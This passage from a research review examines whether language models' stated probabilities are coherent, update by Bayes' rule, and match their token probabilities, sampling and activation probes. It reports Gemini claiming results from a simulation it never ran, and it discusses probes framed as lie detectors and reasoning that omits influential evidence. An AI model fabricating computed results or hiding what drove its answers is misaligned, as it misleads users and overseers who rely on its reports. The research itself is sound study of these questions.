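The residual doesn't show whether the direct answer or the sum is more accurate. When the residual was above 0.5, the sum was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. Over all questions, the sum was closer 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. Replacing every direct answer with the sum would make the numbers coherent but, with most of these models, slightly less accurate.

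### Contradictory forecasts of world events

Potash's questions are all about invented situations. *From Prompts to Posteriors*, by Linus Filbry, Luckeciano Melo and Yarin Gal, starts with real forecasts and then turns to updating. Filbry and colleagues took forecasting questions from the ForecastBench collection and looked for Dutch books in 30 scenarios. Ten paired an event with its opposite, ten used a series of six thresholds, and ten reworded the same question.

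In separate conversations, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. It gave a Chinese blockade of Taiwan before September 2026 a 35% chance and no blockade an 88% chance, for a total of 123%. It also gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of Donbas in October 2026, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. The other two models, Gemma 4 31B from Google and Qwen 2.5 32B from Alibaba, made similar errors. For nearly every combination of model and rule, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation.

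When the earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation, violations fell to three of the 30 scenarios for Gemini and one for Gemma. GPT-OSS-120B also improved when it saw all the stock questions together. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the basic rules but have no lasting shared representation to draw on in separate conversations. Three violations in 30 scenarios are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 27%.

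The violation rates for separate conversations also need careful interpretation, because Filbry and colleagues count every deviation, however small. Gemma's 15% for a blockade and 80% for none, which total 95%, count the same as Gemini's total of 123%. Random variation between runs can create a violation by itself. Some of the rewordings also change the meaning. One pair asks whether courts will "block" restrictions on postal ballots and whether they will "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's 70% for blocking and 60% for striking down may be coherent. Gemini's 30% and 35% are still incoherent on that reading, because blocking should be at least as likely as striking down.

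### Twenty questions and invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues tested updating on two tasks by comparing models with an ideal reasoner that sees the same evidence and applies Bayes' rule exactly.

In 20 Questions, the model tries to identify an animal through yes-or-no questions. After each answer, it rates how well every animal on a changing list of candidates fits all the answers so far, and the researchers rescale these ratings to add up to one. The ideal reasoner multiplies the model's own probabilities for the single answers and rescales the products. Suppose the model gives "yes" to "Does it swim?" a probability of 0.9 for an otter and 0.2 for a cat, and "no" to "Is it a common pet?" a probability of 0.9 for an otter and 0.1 for a cat. The products are 0.81 and 0.02, so if these are the only candidates, the otter should get 0.81 / 0.83 = 0.98. If the model gives it 0.75, that is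 inconsistent with its probabilities for the single answers. Factual errors about otters don't affect the score, because the ideal reasoner uses the same probabilities as the model.

The other task, ProteinWorld, has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the model's opinions. The prompt describes eight fictional proteins, how their properties vary and what six experiments measure. The model chooses experiments and updates its probabilities for the proteins after each result. Filbry and colleagues generated five such worlds and made each protein the right answer once per world, which gave 40 runs.

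A smaller example with four proteins shows the arithmetic. All four start at 0.25, and an experiment finds that a property called the Helix-Torsion Index is −1.466. Among samples of the protein Xylocorein, the index follows a bell curve with mean −0.784 and variance 0.430. The height of that curve at the measured value is

1/√(2π × 0.430) × e^(−(−1.466 + 0.784)² / (2 × 0.430)) = 0.354

For Nebulase the height is 0.012, and for the other two proteins it is practically zero. Xylocorein's probability is therefore 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012) = 0.967, or odds of 29 to 1 over Nebulase. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave Xylocorein 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357, odds of less than 2 to 1. With reasoning, it gave the correct probabilities, 0.967 and 0.033.

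The full experiments show the same contrast. Without reasoning, all five open models diverged badly from the ideal reasoner in both tasks after only a few pieces of evidence, which led them to choose worse questions and experiments. By the end, an ideal reasoner that chose its own experiments gave the true answer a probability more than 30 percentage points higher than any model did. The stronger models usually picked the right protein but gave it too much or too little probability, and the weaker ones did no better than guessing.

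Three of the five models have a reasoning mode. With it on, all three came very close to the exact answer in ProteinWorld, however many experiments they had run. Gemma 4 31B identified the proteins as well as the ideal reasoner did, and was mostly consistent for up to ten questions in the animal game. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic slips and cases where the model ran out of tokens before it finished.

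The improvement in the animal game is harder to interpret because Filbry and colleagues measured probabilities differently with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, they compared the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No", but with reasoning, they used the probabilities the model wrote. Post-trained models tend to put nearly all their token probability on the likelier option, so some of the apparent failure without reasoning may come from using token probabilities. In ProteinWorld, the model wrote its probabilities in both conditions.

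The results are also relevant to programs that do the updating outside the model. One such program, BED-LLM, uses the model only to estimate how likely an answer is for a given animal, and does the rest of the calculation itself. Its developers found that it outperformed an unaided model at guessing the animal. When Filbry and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer reasoning models, the unaided models identified the animal about as often as BED-LLM did.

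### Problems that need a computer

The harder version of ProteinWorld has no formula for the answer. The properties depend on one another in complicated ways, so the solver has to draw many random samples and average the results, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the ability to run Python code. The table shows Gemini's probabilities for one example with four proteins and two experimental results.

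| Protein | Correct | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Glycorectin | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Luminase | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.00 |

With reasoning alone, the model set up the problem correctly and recognised that it needed a simulation, but then reported results from a simulation it had not run. Its probability of 0.85 for Somatoplexin looks calculated, but no calculation supports it. When told not to simulate, the model reasoned from each protein's average properties and assigned zero probability to two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being the right one. Assigning zero is especially harmful because, under Bayes' rule, no later evidence can raise it.

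With code, Gemini wrote a correct program that drew a million samples per protein, and the small remaining errors are about what random sampling would produce. It also matched the ideal reasoner over the full set of runs. These results cover only one model, which is old by late 2026. Not every model invents results, either. Gemma 4 31B noticed that it couldn't run code and went straight to an approximation.

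### Reacting too little or too much

Earlier work measured updating in models that can't reason before they answer. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, introduced the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. For two rival hypotheses, c₁ and c₂, and a piece of evidence x, they compute an expected and an observed update:

expected = ln[P(x given c₁) / P(x given c₂)]

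observed = ln[P(c₁ given x) / P(c₂ given x)] − ln[P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

Under Bayes' rule the two are equal. The coefficient is the correlation between them over 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and conversation.

Suppose a remark about telescopes is four times as likely to come from a physicist as from a poet. The expected update is ln 4 = 1.39, which would move even odds to 4 to 1. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's updates were on average 0.46 times as large as expected, which would move even odds to only about 1.9 to 1.

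That model had a coefficient of 0.74, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama had 0.66. Larger models scored higher in all five families, with one exception among the GPT-2 models. But a correlation can't detect a constant proportional shortfall, so a model that always changed its probabilities half as much as it should would still get a perfect coefficient of 1. Imran and colleagues tested only base models with up to about 15 billion parameters and used the token probabilities of short phrases as credences. The size of the shortfall varied with how improbable the wording of the evidence was, so it may partly reflect which phrases are common.

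Chat models sometimes seem to have the opposite fault. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models 100 tosses of a biased coin, one at a time. After h heads in t tosses, a reasoner who started with no idea of the bias should put the probability of heads on the next toss at (1 + h) / (2 + t). Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1. However, the researchers measured this by telling the models to predict the next toss and reading the token probability of "heads". That probability can be close to 1 even when a model has the correct odds, as GPT-4.1's simulated coin flips showed. The larger models may therefore have learned the bias well and only look overconfident.

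Another test needs no correct answer. If a forecaster at 0.7 expects to be at 0.8 after thinking some more, 0.8 is already the better forecast. A rational forecaster's next change should therefore be unpredictable from the current probability. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, compare the probabilities expressed at the start and end of a model's reasoning, and fit a line:

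change = M × starting probability + constant

M should be zero. A positive M means that high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones tend to fall further, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. They found it in many models, including GPT-4o. It was more common with chain-of-thought reasoning and on forecasting questions. On questions with known outcomes, greater entrenchment was associated with lower accuracy. A second model judged how confident each passage of reasoning sounded, so the scores reflect tone as well as probability.

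*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) used the same slope and found the reverse of entrenchment in reasoning models that chose experiments. New data overrode most of their initial probabilities in the first step. Noise may explain some of this, because a starting probability that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one, which makes the slope negative even when the model's average response is correct. Since noise pushes the slope in that direction, it can't explain the entrenchment that He and colleagues found.

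*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models playing games against others approximately followed Bayes' rule when updating in the early rounds, but departed further from it as the games went on.

### When Bayes' rule makes a forecast worse

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) found that departures from Bayes' rule, which the studies above all count as faults, are often an advantage. They elicited a model's prior probabilities and its likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the exact Bayesian update, and the deviation of the model's own update from it is the "information processing gap". Some ways of getting a model to use evidence produced almost no gap, while others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. These rules of thumb often led to better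 performance on the final task than exact calculation did.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong, which would explain the result. Suppose two symptoms nearly always occur together, and each is three times as likely with a disease as without it. When a doctor reports both, the correct update multiplies the odds of the disease by about three. A model that treats the symptoms as independent would multiply the odds by nine if it followed Bayes' rule. If it instead uses a rule of thumb that multiplies them by four, its answer is inconsistent with its own probabilities but closer to the correct one.

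Potash found that forecasts calculated from a model's own likelihoods are usually no more accurate than its direct answers, which fits this explanation. Neither result conflicts with the theorem that for every incoherent forecast there is a more accurate coherent one, because that coherent forecast need not be the one calculated from the model's own likelihoods.

### Why longer reasoning doesn't help

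Filbry and colleagues found that switching reasoning on makes models follow Bayes' rule closely, but Potash found no link between reasoning length and coherence. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer. Grok, GLM and Gemini used 9 to 18 times as many and were less coherent.

Those models differ in much more than the length of their reasoning, so Potash also compared each model with itself. Harder questions tend to produce both longer reasoning and larger residuals. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) found that models reasoned for longer about questions on which people were more uncertain. Potash therefore controlled for difficulty by comparing the three wordings of the same question. The wording that led to more reasoning was neither more nor less coherent, with correlations ranging from −0.08 to 0.13 and none distinguishable from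 zero.

These findings are compatible because going from no reasoning to some is a different change from going from some to more, and all of Potash's models reasoned. A model that has to write a probability immediately has no tokens in which to work out the height of a bell curve. A few hundred are often enough, and more may improve the answer very little. Filbry and colleagues saw models reach the right answer in ProteinWorld and then recheck it for thousands of tokens. Accuracy on other tasks can follow a similar pattern. In *MemoReason* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason scored 13 to 15 percentage points higher than its non-reasoning counterpart. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of the model in the stock study, gained 2 to 4 points when its reasoning effort went from low to medium, then lost about 1.6 at high effort.

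The tasks also differ in where the numbers come from. ProteinWorld supplies them all in one conversation, so a model that calculates correctly will be right. Many of Potash's items require the model to choose numbers, and to choose them again in each conversation. Suppose the prompt about the port says only that a storm is "likely". In the conversation about the closure, the model takes this to mean 0.7 and correctly calculates 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. In the conversation about the storm, it answers 0.6. Its answers then imply a closure probability of 0.62, and the residual is 0.31 even though its arithmetic was correct. Reasoning for longer in either conversation wouldn't reveal which number it chose in the other.

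DeepSeek fits this explanation poorly. Its persistent residual was higher on items that state every probability (0.36) than on the worded ones (0.19), though the intervals overlap and the higher figure comes from only 32 questions. The comparison between wordings is also a weak test of longer reasoning, because it relies on incidental differences in length. Potash ran each model at a single effort setting, so the data can't show whether Haiku would become as coherent as Opus with ten times as many tokens.

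## Do different readings of the same model agree?

Different readings of the same model often disagree. In one experiment, a model wrote that it was nearly certain of almost every answer it gave, but it gave about six different answers to the average question when asked 16 times. Most of the forecasts in the last two sections were stated probabilities, so their incoherence might come from the way models express confidence as numbers. If so, another reading of the same model could give better estimates.

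### Certain of six answers at once

Matta and colleagues took three readings from Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. They sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 short factual questions from the SimpleQA collection. After each answer, they asked the model for the probability that the answer was correct. They also took the "True" against "False" reading for each answer and computed its sampling frequency. The paper calls this set of tests C1. *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, a conference page for the same work by Matta, Naphade and Zou, calls it CoherenceBench.

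| Measure | Stated probability | "True" against "False" | Sampling frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between 1 and the total for rival answers | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |
| Calibration error | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| AUROC | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |
| Gap in the product rule | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |

The first row adds up the model's confidence in all the different answers it gave to a question. At most one of them can be right, so the total should be about 1. For stated probabilities it was about 6, the total for six different answers if the model were certain of each. Part of the excess may arise because the model stated each probability after its own reasoning for that answer. But in the true-or-false check, the model saw only the question and the proposed answer, and the totals were nearly as far off. Sampling gets a zero automatically, because shares of the same 16 answers always add up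 to one.

A model that always claimed certainty and was right 22% of the time would have a calibration error of 0.778. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Stated probabilities scored barely above 0.5, while sampling frequency scored much higher. On smaller samples from six other models, sampling frequency had an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.74, so its usefulness depends on the model.

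Llama 3.2 3B had a calibration error of 0 on its sample of SimpleQA questions, but only because it got none right and, judging by its scores, gave every answer a probability of 0.

### Why extreme numbers pass some checks

The last row of the table uses two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. By the product rule, confidence in the full answer should equal confidence in the director's name times confidence in the birthplace once the director is known. A model that writes 1 for everything passes this test, because 1 = 1 × 1. It also gives the same number to every rewording of a question and never gives a hard question more confidence than an easy one. The near-certain readings changed by as little as 0.025 between rewordings and gave the easier question less confidence in as few as 4.9% of cases.

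Sampling frequency covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so inconsistencies can show up in it. It differed by 0.163 on average between two wordings of a question. On 31.0% of the two-step questions, it was lower for the second step alone (the director's birthplace, with the director's name supplied) than for the full question. Matta and colleagues consider this a logical error, because anyone who can answer the full question can answer its second step.

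Matta and colleagues assume that the rule holds for every question, but it holds only when the model already has the first step right. Suppose the model wrongly identifies Anna as the film's director and is confident that she was born in Paris, so it answers "Paris" to the full question in 95% of samples. The easier question states that Boris was the director and asks where he was born. The model has little information about Boris, and its most common answer, "Riga", appears in 40% of samples. Its confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.40 because it has more information about Anna than about Boris, which is not incoherent. The same mistake about the director would also create a large gap in the product rule.

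Sampling error also accounts for some of the 31%. If the long-run frequencies were 0.8 for the full question and 0.9 for the easier one, the frequencies in two sets of 16 samples would be in the wrong order about 14% of the time. The rates for five other models ranged from 14% to 40%, but the reported standard errors imply that each rate is based on at most about 40 questions.

The differences between rewordings are harder to attribute to noise. When Matta and colleagues went from four samples to 16 across six models, the average spread between rewordings grew from 0.438 to 0.508. It would have shrunk if it were only noise. Asking an 8-billion-parameter Llama to think step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and its product-rule gap from 0.244 to 0.144, but barely changed the spread between rewordings, which went from 0.498 to 0.488. Reinforcement learning from human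 preferences slightly improved the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama but lowered its AUROC from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than guessing.

### Dice that favour 1

In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) compared how 12 open models answered multiple-choice questions about random events with how they continued short texts about the same events. The texts involved dice, coins and random choices. One described a fair six-sided die and ended "The die lands on face". The researchers called the token probabilities for the continuation the model's "revealed belief".

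Models that gave the right probability of 1/6 in the multiple-choice test still put far too much token probability on the die landing on 1. When a person in the text chose at random between equally likely options, the models favoured the first one listed. An earlier roll, which should be irrelevant, also affected their predictions of the next. The completions were often less accurate than the multiple-choice answers.

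These biases would ruin a simulation of a dice game, but it is doubtful that they reveal beliefs, as it was for the models whose simulated coin always landed heads. Mondal and colleagues show that the two readings differ, but calling the completion a "revealed belief" assumes that it is the reading that reflects what the model believes.

### Two readings with opposite errors

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) kept the questions the same and changed only the reading. They used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which was right. For example, a statement might follow from a passage (entailment), contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked whether it was right and, separately, whether it was not right. The two probabilities should add up to one.

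They took two readings from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, with its reasoning switched off. For the first, they compared the token probabilities of "yes" and "no", and for the second, they asked the model to write both probabilities. They also tested Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text and was trained to make calibrated decisions.

| 480 pairs of questions | Jev | Qwen, token probabilities | Qwen, written probabilities |
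|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum minus 1 | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs off by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| "Yes" to both questions | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| "No" to both questions | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Qwen's token probabilities rejected both a claim and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. On average, they were 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and only 0.42 for "the label is not entailment". Its written probabilities erred in the opposite direction, more often accepting both. Both readings used the same weights and questions, so where they differ, at most one can be faithful, unless asking for a written probability changes the model's credence.

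Exactly one of the three labels applies, so the probability for a single label should average 1/3, whichever answers are right. Qwen's written probabilities averaged 0.34, its token probabilities 0.24 and Jev's probabilities 0.38. The written probabilities do best on this measure, but they are very coarse, with 70% of them either 0.95 or 0.05. Two such numbers usually add up to exactly one, which helps explain why fewer of Qwen's written pairs than of Jev's had sums off by more than 0.1. The written pairs that were off tended to be far off.

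Jev's errors were largest where it was uncertain. They averaged 0.142 when its probability for a label was between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when that probability was within 0.1 of 0 or 1. Greater confidence doesn't explain Jev's lead over the token probabilities, because on 253 pairs where both systems gave a label about the same probability, Jev's sums were off by 0.028 and Qwen's by 0.257.

Training a model to return probabilities still doesn't make it coherent. Jev's probabilities for the three labels, asked about one at a time, added up to 1.14 on average. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) reports larger gaps. Joy asked Jev and Laya, a small open decision model, to sort 2,500 requests and questions into categories, both directly and in two steps, first choosing a broad category and then a narrow one within it. The two routes should give each broad category the same total probability.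 Making them match would require moving 22% to 35% of Jev's probability between broad categories, depending on the dataset, and 42% to 69% of Laya's.

On one dataset with 150 narrow categories, the two-step route lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3. Some of the disagreement may come from the interface, because Laya's software sets the temperature according to the number of options in a question. Joy treats the results as facts about the outputs and says claims about a model's internal beliefs would need further evidence.

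### What a better-calibrated probe shows

Sarfati and colleagues found that a probe on a model's activations can be better calibrated than the probability the model writes. Their main test used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a smaller relative of the forecasting model whose reasoning they studied. Its forecasts were right 70% of the time when it wrote 0.93 and 44% of the time when it wrote 0.75. The written probabilities had an expected calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the probe. The probe also did better on news from two sources unlike its training data, though its error rose to 0.140 on one of them.

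In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the model's stated probabilities separated right forecasts from wrong ones as well as the probe did, with AUROCs of 0.758 and 0.756. For this model, those figures don't support the conclusion, suggested by the title, that the probe shows what the model really believes. The probe's advantage was that its probabilities were better scaled. Someone with a record of past forecasts could get much of the same improvement by replacing a stated 0.93 with 0.70 and a stated 0.75 with 0.44. Those replacements would describe how often the model had been right, not what it believed, and the probe was trained on the same kind of record.

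A probe can produce a number that no part of the model represents. Suppose a model writes 0.8 for every football forecast, and half of the forecasts come true. Its activations encode that a question is about football, so a probe trained on outcomes learns to return 0.5 for these questions. That estimate matches how often the forecasts come true, but the model's credence may still be 0.8, in which case its written answer was faithful.

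Two findings from Sarfati and colleagues support this worry. The model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the news articles in the prompt mentioned the correct answer, and on about 30% when they didn't. Probes that read only the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already reached an AUROC of about 0.76. A probe could therefore get much of its signal from how helpful the articles look. The probability estimates also depended on the probe's design. Two kinds of probe ranked the forecasts about equally well, but only one was persistently overconfident. If the activations held a single credence, at least one of the two probes was misreading it.

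The evidence from other models is stronger. For GLM-4.5-Air, an open model that the researchers left unchanged, the probe had an AUROC of 0.783, against 0.691 for the stated probability. The probe kept its advantage after they removed cases in which the reasoning mentioned a probability, so this model's activations contain information about its accuracy that is missing from its stated probabilities. For the related GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe was much better calibrated than the stated probability (an error of 0.054 against 0.287), but its advantage in ranking was no longer statistically clear after a similar correction.

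The comparison was fairer on mathematics problems, because the researchers also used known answers to correct the other confidence measures. For a Qwen model trained to state calibrated confidence, the corrected stated confidence had a lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe ranked the answers better. For the same model without that training, the probe did better on both measures.

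An earlier paper, *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), warned against calling such disagreements lies. It compared probes with the probabilities that models gave to factual statements. The probes were more accurate, but often only because they were better calibrated on answers the model was unsure about. Sometimes each method did better on different questions, and combining them improved accuracy. Deception was one of three possible kinds of disagreement, and a model that conceals nothing can produce the other two.

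Sarfati and colleagues also describe their probes as lie detectors. They removed one news article at a time from the prompt and found 460 cases in which the stated probability moved by more than 0.05. In 107 of them, the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those cases. This result is useful for auditing the written reasoning, which left out evidence that affected the stated probability. But these cases are no evidence that the stated probability was dishonest, because it changed when the evidence was removed and the probe's estimate usually moved with it.

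### Probes aren't coherent either

If a model had coherent beliefs but its stated probabilities distorted them, probes might recover those beliefs. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) give the most direct evidence in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They trained probes on 12 open models to classify statements about cities, medicines and word meanings as true, false or neither. The "neither" statements contained invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

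They measured how well a model's beliefs hold up alongside its other opinions. A model may strongly support "Oslo is in Norway" while also finding "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which would make the belief about Norway fragile. They paired each statement P that the probe classified as a belief with every statement x that the model didn't disbelieve, and applied a second probe to "Given x, P". The stability of P is the fraction of these pairings in which P keeps enough support to count as a belief. The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings.

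The coherence check used a logic in which "Given x, P" is neither true nor false when x is false. The conditional can then be true only if P is true, so it can't be more likely to be true than P is. If the probe gives "Oslo is in Norway" 0.90 and "Given that Surat is in India, Oslo is in Norway" 0.91, the numbers are incoherent. Each pair of statements has four such limits, and at most 0.21% of pairs satisfied all four in any combination of model and subject.

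Most of the violations were small. To become coherent, the nine probabilities for a pair typically had to change by 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for word meanings (root mean square). That is close enough for many purposes, but the probes didn't find a perfectly coherent belief system behind the incoherent answers. The errors could also come from the probes, since different probes handled the single statements and the conditionals. A simpler type of probe produced larger violations on the same models. Dies and colleagues describe the probabilities as estimates of support, not direct observations of a credence.

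Their measure does predict some behaviour. They paired beliefs that had about the same probe probability but differed in stability, then had a user disagree with the model three times. The less stable belief moved more on average in 10 of the 12 models for each subject. The effect was often uncertain, since the confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. Still, the pattern suggests that the probe picks up something about how a model treats a claim.

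### "Perhaps" and "I think"

Most people don't ask a model for a number, so the only sign of uncertainty they see is its wording. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that wording matches sampling frequency in 16 models on 10 datasets. A second model rated how decisive each claim sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers then sampled 20 more responses and used the share that agreed with the claim as the model's confidence. The faithfulness of a claim is one minus the gap between its decisiveness and the model's confidence. The researchers averaged faithfulness so that every level of confidence counted equally, which stops a model from scoring well merely because it is usually confident.

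Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. They often didn't hedge even when their sampled answers disagreed widely. Using the best of several simple instructions for each dataset raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. Two methods designed to improve calibration against the facts lowered scores from above 0.5 to between 0.10 and 0.29. MetaFaith, which uses a language model to write instructions for the tested model to reflect on its own confidence, improved faithfulness by up to 61%.

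The scale is easy to misread. Yona and colleagues report that the best current models score 0.5 to 0.7 and say that 0.5 corresponds to wording unrelated to confidence. That is right for a model that always sounds certain, because its faithfulness on each claim equals its confidence c, and the average of c from 0 to 1 is 0.5. But a model that hedged every claim to exactly 0.5 would also ignore its confidence, and its score would be

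1 − average of |0.5 − c| = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75

A model could therefore score better than most of the tested models by saying "maybe" about everything. Correlations avoid this problem, but they are weak. Across the datasets in *MetaFaith*, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence was between −0.25 and 0.25 for 14 of the 16 models, and negative for some of those.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use hedges consistently, even if each model uses them in its own way. For example, if a model wrote "perhaps" whenever its sampling frequency was about 0.8, a reader who knew this could convert the word to a number. For 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they calculated the model's average sampling confidence when it used each hedge on one set of questions, then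 used that average to predict its confidence when it used the same hedge on other questions. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 0.11 on new questions of the same type and by 0.26 on other types.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its average confidence varied very little from one hedge to another. If "perhaps" and "almost certainly" both go with a confidence of 0.9, a reader can translate them accurately but can't use them to tell more confident answers from less confident ones. Most models ranked their expressions in a similar order across subjects, but much of that agreement came from sentences with no hedge. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, the rank correlation between subjects fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left those sentences out.

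Reasoning models are harder to assess because their long chains of thought are full of doubts and corrections. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence expressed in the wording of each reasoning step with three measures of internal confidence. The correlation was 0.445 for a measure based on token probabilities, 0.210 for one that also used activations, and 0.163 for one based on resampling the step. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looked more faithful than the larger QwQ-32B on the first two measures, but less faithful on the resampling measure.

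Gani and colleagues also found that training on reasoning examples lowered the confidence of models' wording more than their internal confidence. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while its confidence measured by token probabilities fell only from 0.91 to 0.82. They conclude that the training made its wording less faithful. That conclusion depends on accepting token probabilities as a measure of confidence in a claim. If a model almost always writes "let me check" at a certain point, those words have a high token probability only because they are predictable. The instructions that had helped ordinary models in *MetaFaith* made almost no difference to faithfulness for these models.

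The most ambitious follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026), trains models to make the readings agree. The model writes a confidence after each sentence and earns more reward the closer that number is to its sampling frequency. The reward also depends on correctness, calibration and format. The model also predicts what share of its numbers will be close enough to the sampling frequencies. If it predicts 0.9 and the true share is 0.6, the accuracy of its prediction is 1 − (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.91. When a response's faithfulness is above average, training multiplies that advantage by one plus this accuracy, here 1.91. Finally, a second model turns the numbers into suitable hedges.

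This extra feedback improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning, and the gains carried over to tasks outside the single training dataset. The trained models' written confidence matches their sampling frequency more closely, which helps anyone who would otherwise have to draw 20 samples. But this match makes the written number faithful only if sampling frequency equals the model's credence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has the same limit. It rewrites a model's hedges after the model has answered, so its results can be no better than the confidence signal it starts from.

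## Do models act on the probabilities they state?

Capable recent models mostly make decisions that fit the probabilities they state, with small but measurable exceptions. Older and weaker models often act against theirs, especially when they have to bet. Different readings of the same model can disagree, and the readings alone don't show which of them, if any, is its credence. Decisions are useful evidence here because a credence should guide what its holder does, which is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements for a belief.

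### One choice, two unknowns

The difficulty is that a choice depends on preferences as well as beliefs. Suppose a model has to decide whether a patient needs a heart scan. An unnecessary scan has cost c₁ and a missed case has cost c₂. If the credence in heart disease is p, a scan has an expected cost of (1 − p)c₁ and no scan has an expected cost of p·c₂, so the scan is better when

p > c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

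If a missed case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the threshold for recommending a scan is 0.1, and if the two are equally bad, it is 0.5. When a model writes 0.3 and recommends no scan, that single choice can't show whether it has a credence of 0.3 and weighs the two errors equally, or has a credence of 0.05 and treats a missed case as nine times as bad.

A model might ignore what an experimenter tells it about how bad each outcome would be. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, later retitled *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, instead treat the model's preferences as unknown and look for patterns that no stable preferences could explain. They ask for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, because stating a belief can change the choice that follows, as it sometimes does in people. They allow for some randomness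 in choices, and for the agent giving some probabilities too much or too little weight, as people who dislike risk do.

### Choices that reveal extra information

Their independence condition requires that, among patients with the same stated probability, the model's choices be unrelated to who is actually ill. If the stated number is the model's credence, the choice depends only on that number, the model's preferences and chance, none of which differs between ill and healthy patients with the same number.

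Suppose a model reads the medical records of 100 patients and gives each a 0.3 probability of heart disease. Thirty of them have it, so the model is perfectly calibrated on these patients. In separate conversations, it diagnoses heart disease in 24 of the 30 ill patients and 7 of the 70 healthy ones. Of the patients it diagnoses, 77% are ill, compared with 9% of the others. The records must contain signs that separate the two groups, and the model used them to make the diagnoses but not to estimate the probabilities. Giving extra weight to avoiding missed cases can't explain the pattern, because that weight would apply equally to all 100 patients.

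A model can also fail this condition without withholding anything. For example, it might be more cautious with older patients, and among patients to whom it assigns a 0.3 probability of illness, the older ones might be ill more often than the younger ones.

Random variation in the stated probability has a similar effect. Suppose the model states 0.3 for every patient in a group, but its credence is 0.2 for half of them and 0.4 for the rest, and it diagnoses only the patients at 0.4. If those credences are accurate, 40% of the diagnosed patients and 20% of the others are ill. The diagnoses then give information about who is ill that the stated probabilities don't, even though the stated probabilities are right on average. Such variation is common. When Yamin and colleagues repeated a question, GPT-5's stated probability had a standard deviation of about 0.09 with high reasoning and 0.11 with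 minimal reasoning.

### Choices that move in one direction

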